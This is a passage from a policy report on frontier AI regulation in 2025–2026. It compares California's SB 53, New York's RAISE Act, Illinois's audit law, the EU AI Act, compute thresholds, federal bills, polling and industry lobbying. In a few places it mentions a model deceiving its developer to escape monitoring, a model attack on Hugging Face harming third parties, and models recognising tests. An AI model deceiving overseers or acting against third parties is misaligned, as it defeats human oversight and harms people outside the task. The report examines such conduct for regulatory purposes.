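Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), became the basis for SB 53. Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain that the law relies on companies to design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives the state some power to check.

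Under California's law, a developer with a model trained using more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new frontier model when it releases it. If the developer also has revenue above $500 million, it must publish and follow a safety framework, and summarize for the state its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. The law also protects employees who warn of serious dangers. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators dropped an earlier version's requirement for independent audits from 2030 and raised the revenue threshold to meet opponents' concerns. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

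New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. That version would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after the legislature agreed to amend it. IAPP's *The new frontier* reports that the amendment became law in March 2026 and made New York's law closely match California's.

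| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computing | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | No ban | No ban after the amendment |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None | None |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat | 72 hours |
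| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of computing, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 |

New York also set up an office within its Department of Financial Services. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, large developers pay fees to support it, and the department can write further rules on reporting and publication. Only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties, so a victim can't use the law to claim damages.

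Illinois added the audit that California had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) calls it the only US law that requires AI developers to have an independent third party audit their safety practices. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) finds the rest of the act similar to the other two laws in requiring developers of large frontier models to publish their safety protocols and risk assessments and to report critical incidents to the state.

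*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute paper comparing the three laws, concludes that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. This support is significant because the think tank usually favours free markets.

### What disclosure has and hasn't achieved

SB 53 has made it riskier for a company to ignore its own safety framework, because the state can fine it for doing so. But the company still writes the framework and can weaken it at any time, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 had been in force for almost two months when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. The law didn't require Anthropic to keep the promise, only to explain the change, and that explanation is useful to critics and other legislators.

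The duty to report incidents has a larger gap. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the state laws generally count an event as a critical safety incident only if it does harm, such as killing or injuring someone. California makes an exception to this requirement when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. The attack on Hugging Face is not known to have injured anyone, so whether OpenAI had to report it would depend on that narrow exception. The Medicare breach would be at least as hard to fit within the exception. An aviation regulator that heard only about fatal crashes would not learn of the near misses that help to prevent them, and the most informative AI incidents so far have been near misses.

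There is little public evidence on compliance, partly by design. Companies send incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, which doesn't have to publish its first anonymized summary until 2027. In its suit against OpenAI, California seeks penalties under the much older Unfair Competition Law. Ziosi and colleagues list basic choices in putting SB 53 into practice, including which companies it should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. They want the state to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

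Newsom has since moved back towards stricter rules. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, reports that Newsom told state agencies on 18 September to draw up safety regulations. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out the recommendations that followed two months later. Under these recommendations, which are still only proposals, the state would set baseline standards itself and require independent testing throughout training and use. It could also order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

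SB 1047, California's 2024 bill, included both audits and a shutdown capability. One can read the two-year gap as time lost, or as time in which California learned what to regulate. The bill would have required safeguards against catastrophic cyberattacks when no model could yet carry one out, so the state already had a reasonable idea of what to regulate there. But no version of the bill capped recursive self-improvement, and few legislators in 2024 would have known how to write such a cap.

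### Europe's law and its delay

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Since 2 August 2025, developers have had to document new models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. The developer of such a model must also evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

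Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is larger. For a company with revenue of $50 billion a year, 3% is $1.5 billion. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which the same company takes in about every ten minutes. Four months is too short to judge whether the Commission will use its power. There is better evidence of developers' willingness to comply, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code of practice in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that reject the code still have to obey the AI Act.

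The Act's rules for high-risk uses have worked less well. They cover AI that helps to decide, for example, who gets a job or a loan, and AI built into products such as medical devices. The first of these duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported that an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July, six days before they were due. The amendment moved the two main start dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, delays of 16 and 12 months.

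The technical standards meant to tell companies how to comply were not ready. Critics who think early rules are badly aimed can cite this, because the EU set a deadline before anyone had worked out what meeting it would involve. Companies that prepared on time also spent money earlier than rivals who bet on a delay, and may be slower to prepare for the next deadline. But the EU amended the law to fix the problem before the duties took effect, and it left the main duties for general-purpose models in place. Frontier developers are few, and they already did some of the required testing, so they needed standards less than thousands of employers and banks did.

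### How a computing threshold aged

The clearest test of whether early rules age badly is their threshold for training compute, the number of operations used to train a model. California and New York set it at 10^26, ten times the EU's threshold (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). Training compute is convenient for a law because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

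Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that pushed the frontier forward, were trained with less computing power than SB 53's threshold for a frontier model, based on a December statement by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). So a little over 14 months after Newsom signed SB 53, its definition of a frontier model left out most of the year's models from one of the leading frontier developers.

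Counting the computing differently would not bring them under the law. SB 53 counts the computing used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, cites a clarification from Anthropic that its figure includes training after the first stage. In many cases the total was considerably below 10^26. The law doesn't count the computing a model uses to answer questions, even though more of it can improve the answers. The definition also doesn't mention the computing used to train a larger model whose answers a developer then uses to train a smaller one.

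A company becomes a frontier developer once it has one model above the 10^26 threshold. It must then publish a framework, and the law protects its employees. A commenter on backslashN's post guesses that Claude Mythos and Claude Fable exceed the threshold and that several of the Opus models don't. If so, SB 53 still covers Anthropic, but it doesn't require a report when the company releases one of the smaller models, and it may not cover incidents involving them. Anthropic publishes reports on those models anyway. A less open company that kept every model just below the threshold would have none of these duties in California or New York.

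Better algorithms widen the gap. Bengio and colleagues estimate that training algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer could match a 2025 model trained with 10^26 operations using 4 × 10^25 in 2026 and 1.6 × 10^25 in 2027. By 2028 it would need only 6.4 × 10^24, which is below even the EU's threshold.

A lower compute threshold may cover start-ups as well as the leading developers. In October 2026 David Sacks attacked a draft federal bill that he said Anthropic had written, because it treated models above 10^25 operations as frontier models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that he predicted the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and damage start-ups. As chips get cheaper, more small companies will be able to afford 10^25 operations. But a threshold of 10^26 would leave out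 most of Anthropic's 2026 models, so no single threshold now separates the most capable models from the rest. A revenue test can protect start-ups without exempting the leaders' more efficient models. The federal draft that the Future of Privacy Forum examined covers only developers with gross revenue above $50 million.

Someone also has to be able to change the definition quickly. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), California relies on recommendations to the legislature, while New York lets its regulator make rules. The European Commission can change its threshold, and it can apply the stricter duties to a model below the threshold if it judges the model to be as risky as those above. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have let a state agency reset the computing threshold from 2027, so in this respect it might have been easier to keep up to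 date than SB 53, which he signed.

California's legislators foresaw part of the problem. They warned in SB 53 that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require new legislation (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025). They didn't mention frontier models that need less computing than expected.

Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Developers would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea and publishes Anthropic's own figures, but sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. One is that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning,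 so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in their software or hacking abilities.

The example is strong evidence against writing a fixed number into a statute, but weaker evidence that California should have waited, because a duty to publish a framework or protect whistleblowers works the same way whatever the number is. The problem is more serious for rules that depend entirely on computing power. backslashN worries about international agreements that would monitor large computing clusters, because a dangerous model might soon need only a cluster small enough to escape notice.

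### One country, many state laws

Critics also object to the number of state laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* summarises the order's main claim, that 50 different sets of rules would slow innovation and make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. The order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. But a president can't cancel a state law by order. That takes Congress or a court, and in July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.

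The GW Regulatory Studies Center counts nearly 1,200 state bills on AI, 150 of which became law. The R Street Institute worries in *AI Policy Contagion* that bad ideas spread before anyone has tested them. One example is a California requirement that large online platforms label AI-generated content. Governor Newsom asked the legislature to fix it before it took effect, but by then similar proposals had reached New York, Florida and Virginia.

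The objection is much weaker for frontier models, since only a few of those 150 laws concern them. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) stresses how similar the two states' laws are, and KPMG expects that such laws could become a national standard in practice. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safety framework costs $1 million to prepare and another $50,000 to adapt for each state. Complying in all 50 states would cost $3.5 million, or 0.7% of revenue for a developer just above the $500 million threshold. If every state required a different framework, the total would be $50 million. The cost depends on whether states keep copying each other, and on whether later ones accept the audit that Illinois requires or demand their own.

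Agreement between states strengthens a different complaint, that legislators in a few large Democratic states are imposing their will on the whole country. Frazier and Thierer make this objection in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), writing for a venture capital firm that invests in AI, make a legal version of it in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*. They think Congress should govern the national AI market while states police harmful uses within their borders. They also think some state bills impose costs on other states that far outweigh the local benefits. But other states share the benefits too. If a report to California reveals a dangerous flaw in a model, people in Texas are also safer, just as European patients gained from American stent trials.

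The states' main defence is that Congress had not acted. UC Davis points out that they had been leading on AI legislation for five years before the order. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* links the passage of the Illinois bill to a year of successful efforts to prevent federal action. A national law would be better than three state laws in some ways, since it could draw on intelligence agencies and would cover every developer selling in the country. Overriding the state laws without replacing them would only remove the few duties that exist.

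Even a federal copy of SB 53 might leave the public less protected in the long run if it stopped states from adding to it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) says that a national law would need emergency powers that SB 53 lacks, because warning officials of an imminent catastrophe does little good if they have no authority to respond. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) weighed the same tradeoff in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from summer 2026. He called it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged that it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state laws.

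### The White House Accord

While Congress debated, the administration turned to voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that the White House then set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In December the force gave the companies until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Reuters named six that had agreed to hire auditors and form internal safety teams: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

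The Accord improves on the commitments of 2023, which had no outside check. But the companies choose and pay their auditors, so Karpf's comparison with Arthur Andersen applies here too. The minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors are due, so a company may have to hire an auditor before either of them knows what the audit should cover. No law requires a company to stay in the Accord if an auditor finds a serious problem. The government still has some influence, because it is a large customer and can put pressure on companies in other ways. That pressure may work, but it depends on the priorities of whoever is president.

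### Three bills in Congress

Congress has moved faster than usual. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. They based it on the discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which had come out seven weeks earlier. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state laws.

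By early December, there were three stronger proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up testing for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

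| | SAFE AI | MONITOR | FRONTIER (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Power to block | The Commerce Secretary can stop a release | No release without approval | The government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |
| Pace of development | The regulator can limit the growth of capabilities or the inputs to development | No direct limit | No direct limit, but it treats self-improvement as a catastrophic risk |

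MONITOR is the closest to licensing. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect turn the administration's current approach into law, which suggests that the "voluntary" federal review already works somewhat like an approval. MONITOR's burden would depend mostly on how long approval takes. FRONTIER is the lightest of the three. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, describe it as a federal floor, so states could demand more. But without binding standards, a company and the government could disagree about which models are too dangerous until the government tried to block one.

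SAFE AI would have covered the summer's incidents best. Its evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, and the government would not depend on an auditor paid by the company. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which describes the attack on Hugging Face almost exactly. Like existing liability law, though, it could not make a bankrupt company pay for a catastrophe.

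SAFE AI is also the first of these bills to deal directly with the pace of AI development, as Amodei had urged in November. It would let the regulator require meaningful human oversight of AI research, which would in effect ban fully automated research. But a limit on "inputs" could repeat the problem with the 10^26 threshold if the regulator counted only computing, and a limit on capabilities would need tests that models can't identify as tests and that don't quickly become too easy. The regulator could at least revise its limits without a new statute.

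The bill's largest weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If the length of tasks AI can handle keeps tripling each year, it will be about five times as long by then. The government needs some of that time to hire evaluators and write standards, and the EU's experience shows the problems that arise when a deadline comes before the standards are ready. Reporting duties need much less preparation. The largest developers already report to California, so Congress could start a federal version within weeks and define incidents broadly enough to include the near misses that state law leaves out.

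## Surveys of opinion and records of lobbying

Most American voters want AI to develop more slowly, but AI companies are spending heavily on both sides of the question. Most of the public already held this view before the attack on Hugging Face. In February 2026, 63% of adults said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace about right and 2% thought it too slow, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that opinion leaned negative even among younger adults, although more people were using chatbots.

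### What people say about the pace

In one of the better polls since the summer, 64% of adults said AI technology in the United States was developing too fast, rather than not fast enough or at about the right pace (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults in late September, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. It recruits its panel by random selection instead of accepting volunteers, so the panel is more likely to resemble the country.

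*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares this result with other national polls. The table shows four of them, all from September and October 2026.

| Poll | Sample | Answer | Everyone | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | 2,140 adults | AI is developing too fast | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| Quinnipiac | 1,202 adults | Stop or slow down until safety can be evaluated | 77% | Not published | Not published |
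| CBS News/YouGov | 2,051 adults | Stop or slow down | 55% | 68% | 41% |
| The Economist/YouGov | 1,381 registered voters | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 82% | 59% |

Quinnipiac and CBS polled the country about a week apart, yet their results on slowing AI development differ by 22 points. Quinnipiac offered the option that companies "should slow down developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated". CBS asked what companies should do about the speed of research and development, without giving a reason to slow down or saying when the slowdown would end. People probably accept a delay more readily when they know what it is for. Quinnipiac's higher figure is therefore a better guide to support for testing models first, and CBS's lower figure to support for slowing down in general.

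### When the question mentions a cost

*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that about eight in ten registered voters in a December 2025 Fox News poll preferred careful AI development to manage the risks, while two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. The poll is the closest test of the claim, often made by opponents of a slowdown, that voters would change their minds if they thought about China. The majority for careful development was larger than the 59% who told Fox a month later that the use of AI was moving too quickly.

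Mentioning China didn't produce a majority for speed. But the two Fox questions also differ in other ways, and "careful" is an attractive word that doesn't have to mean slow. A proper test would use the same question for the whole sample but mention China to only half of it.

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on an AP-NORC poll in which about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half gave the same importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. The poll asked about each priority separately, so respondents did not have to choose between them.

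In an August 2026 survey described in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 59% wanted strict regulation because of AI's potential risks, and 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. Making people choose is a fairer test of support for rules than asking about speed alone, but "innovation" is still vague. Someone who supports strict rules might feel differently about a rule that delayed a cancer treatment by a year, or might support an even stricter one if the delay were only a week.

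In December 2026 Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, released its own poll on the next presidential election, which found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown, according to Hashim and colleagues. Transformer isn't neutral on this question. In *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Hashim called the president's refusal to slow down "terrible policy". Given how much the wording mattered in September, the size of any majority for a slowdown depends on what the pollster said a slowdown would involve.

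Opinion among AI researchers is harder to measure. July's petition, signed by 1,224 AI workers, shows that many insiders want regulation to slow frontier development, but not what share of the field agrees, because those who disagree wouldn't have signed. The expert panels that forecast AI progress mostly covered what researchers expect to happen, not what governments should do about it.

### What the answers can support

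Surveys can show whether companies' decisions match what the public wants, and the two apparently differ on the speed of AI development. This matters most for the 2023 open letter's argument about legitimacy. Johnson (2026) writes in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* that most voters don't trust the leaders of AI companies to decide in society's best interests. Yet in polling that Hashim and colleagues cite, 60% of the electorate thought AI executives were telling the truth about real dangers. Many voters seem to believe the companies' warnings without wanting them to decide how to respond.

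Most people support regulating AI, but they have no obvious regulator in mind. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job. Balara also found little agreement on who should regulate AI.

A survey also cannot show that a rule would work. Most voters cannot tell whether a safety test can detect a dangerous model, so they can support a law that turns out to be useless. The answer "too fast" also covers several complaints. About as many people in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under human control. The frontier laws in California and New York deal with catastrophic risks, so even if they worked perfectly, they would do little for someone whose main worry is losing a job.

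Some survey answers also overstate how strongly people feel. Hashim and colleagues cite a poll in which 17% of both Trump and Harris voters said AI was almost certain to destroy humanity. But *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in an October New York Times/Siena poll, fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as the issue that mattered most to their vote. People who really expected AI to destroy humanity would presumably rank it above other issues.

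*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports a very different result from NBC's November exit poll, in which 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Both results can be true, because the Times asked people to name one issue of their choice, while NBC mentioned AI and let them call many issues important. AI probably had a small influence on many votes but decided very few.

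### The money in the midterms

Many mildly concerned voters can lose to a few companies with a lot at stake. Suppose a rule is worth $5 to each of 200 million people and costs five companies $100 million each. The public gains $1 billion and the companies lose $500 million, so the rule is worth having. But hardly anyone would spend an afternoon lobbying for $5, while each company would spend $10 million to defeat the rule. This is why the economist Mancur Olson, whom Callander cites, advised people predicting policy to look less at polls and more at organised interests.

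Much of the industry's election money goes through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums but can't give money directly to candidates. Leading the Future, the first large one devoted to AI, started in August 2025. According to Gage, its main donors are the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, who gave $25 million together. The network wants a single federal law to override state laws. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, says it floods the midterms with money to block state rules and punish the lawmakers who push them.

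Its rival, Public First, supports tighter regulation. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on the condition that the money not go to elections, although such a gift can free other funds for campaigning. The industry was therefore funding both sides, and *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (Bond and McDaniel, 2026) attributes the spending to political divisions within the industry.

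Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts gifts from developers, executives and investors, including money to groups that don't disclose their donors. The other figures in the table come from Sledge and Gage and cover only spending on elections.

| Money in the 2026 election cycle | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Gifts from the AI industry to affiliated political groups | More than 180 |
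| Spending by the Leading the Future and Public First networks in primaries | 50.7 |
| Part of that spent on Alex Bores's primary in New York | 21.3 |
| Spending by all AI super PACs up to 6 November | 72.3 |
| Part of that spent by opponents of strict regulation | 27.9 |
| Part of that spent by supporters of stricter regulation | 44.4 |

Supporters of regulation outspent opponents by about 1.6 to 1, so the election was not a contest between industry money and unfunded citizens. The two main networks put 42% of their primary spending into one congressional race, in which Bores was a candidate. He had sponsored New York's RAISE Act as a state legislator, so his defeat would have warned other legislators about the political risk of writing such laws.

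After the primaries, the super PACs became more cautious. Sledge calculates that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October, and the largest network was mostly supporting candidates in safe seats. Observers told him that the industry had underestimated public anger over data centres and jobs. A win in a safe seat is weak evidence that money changes results, but the new member of Congress may still be grateful for the support.

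Leading the Future's side did poorly. Most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First called the outcome "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. Two newer groups that wanted stricter rules did better. One, Tomorrow Together, bought $2.5 million of advertising against Republican senators Jon Husted and Roger Marshall, according to *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (Gold, 2026). Gage reports that all six candidates targeted by Tomorrow Together lost, as did all five targeted by the other group, Guardrails Alliance.

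Eleven wins out of eleven don't prove that the issue decides elections, because political groups like to spend where they expect to win. If each target already had a 90% chance of losing, all eleven would lose about 31% of the time even if the races were independent. The Democrats also did well nationally, and a national swing moves many races together. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. Those votes are clearer evidence of what people think about data centres, but someone can oppose a data centre because of noise or higher electricity bills without having a view on how to test a frontier model.

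Lobbying continues after the election, and its effects are harder to see. Companies in the United States must report what they spend on federal lobbying and which subjects they discuss, but not which sentences they asked legislators to change. Changes to the bills are often better evidence. California's SB 53 lost its audit requirement before it passed, and New York dropped its ban on releasing dangerous models after the legislature had approved it. Both changes moved the law towards what its corporate opponents wanted, though neither proves that lobbyists bought anything, since a good argument can also persuade legislators.

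### Would strict rules shut out rivals?

Critics also see companies' calls for regulation as attempts to influence the rules in their own favor. *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance said the September calls for a slowdown felt like a "Trojan horse". Vance suspects that large companies want burdensome rules to keep out smaller competitors.

*Anthropic Armageddon* (Washington Examiner, 2026), by the technology adviser Eric Miller, makes the accusation in more detail. Miller argues that only rich companies could afford independent testing, and that Anthropic could manage complicated safety rules but a start-up with ten employees could not. He says restrictions on open models, which anyone can download and run, would force businesses to buy access from companies such as Anthropic. He compares this to letting makers of patented drugs design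 the approval process for cheap generic copies. He also objects to Anthropic's support for controls on chip exports, which he says led China to build a stronger chip industry of its own. If so, those controls are a poor way to protect Anthropic from Chinese competition in the long run.

The companies' own positions give the accusation only partial support.

| Proposal | Companies in favour | Companies against |
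|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and, for the safety chapter, xAI | Meta |
| Petition to slow frontier development, 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic | Meta's chief executive |

Google and OpenAI fought SB 1047, while the smaller Anthropic did not. This is evidence against the claim that strict rules mainly protect the established leaders, since those leaders would then be expected to welcome the bill. The positions companies took by 2026 fit the claim better, because two of the leaders supported a slowdown and Meta, which has published many of its models for others to build on, did not. But the evidence of danger had also become much stronger by then, so the change could have come from either fear or a desire for protection from rivals.

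Exemptions for small developers are easier to check. California's thresholds spare Miller's ten-person start-up the law's heaviest duties. A threshold of 10^25 operations, like the one in the federal draft that Sacks attacked, is more worrying. If training cost is proportional to computing, a model at that threshold costs about $10 million to train, a tenth as much as one at California's. Compliance, which The Future Society estimates at €1 million, would then cost roughly a tenth as much as training.

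Exempting small developers would not answer the complaint about open models. Suppose 1,000 start-ups each spend $200,000 a year running a free model published by a larger company. If a regulator blocked the model's successor and each start-up had to spend $500,000 a year on a commercial service instead, they would pay a total of $300 million more a year. Some of that money would become profit for developers of closed models. Blocking the successor would still be worthwhile if it reduced the annual probability of a $200 billion disaster by more than 0.15 percentage points.

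Open models would justifiably fail some safety tests more often, since nobody can recall them and users can remove their safeguards. The sign of regulatory capture would be a rule that demanded a particular method when another would work. For example, a law requiring developers to monitor every use of their models would suit companies that run models on their own computers, but no open developer could obey it, however harmless its model.

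Past cases suggest that the danger increases with the power to refuse approval. RCA used its warnings about FM radio to hold back a rival technology. After the FDA relaxed approval for some medical devices, the number of first-time entrants jumped, which suggests that the old process had kept newcomers out, intentionally or not. A duty to publish a safety framework is a much lower barrier. The accusation is therefore weak against California's disclosure law but stronger against a licensing bill such as MONITOR.

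### Influence in favour of weak rules

Regulatory capture can also produce rules that are too weak, or none at all. Campaign Legal Center compares the AI industry's spending with that of the oil, drug and cryptocurrency industries. It draws the closest parallel with cryptocurrency companies, which spent heavily on elections and lobbying to resist strong oversight. The organisation campaigns against big money in politics, so it chose examples that support its case. Still, they show why the absence of a law is not evidence that the public interest has prevailed. Like Anthropic, Leading the Future's largest donors stand to profit from AI.

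Suspicion about supporters' motives isn't enough to judge whether a rule is good. Rejecting every proposal that an AI company would profit from would rule out both the blocking power that Amodei wants and the federal override of state laws that Leading the Future wants. It is more useful to ask whether the evidence for a proposal comes from someone other than its beneficiaries, and who would lose if the proposal were wrong.

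Several safeguards could limit capture without abandoning regulation. Callander proposes a dedicated agency. Once it exists, a hostile industry would often need a large majority in the legislature to weaken it. The same protection would make a captured agency hard to repair, so its initial design matters a great deal. Callander stresses that legislators can choose in advance whether lawyers, economists or engineers run it. Engineers would understand the models best, but they might also be the most likely to want their next job at an AI developer.

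Legislators could also decide whether to regulate the underlying models or the products that companies build on them. Rules for models would affect a few rich developers, while rules for products would affect thousands of firms with employees in every district, and those firms could become a much larger lobby against regulation. For catastrophic risks, this is a political reason, as well as an economic one, to keep the rules narrow. Publishing every test the regulator uses and every reason for blocking a model would also help, because an open developer could then show that it had met the same standard by another method.
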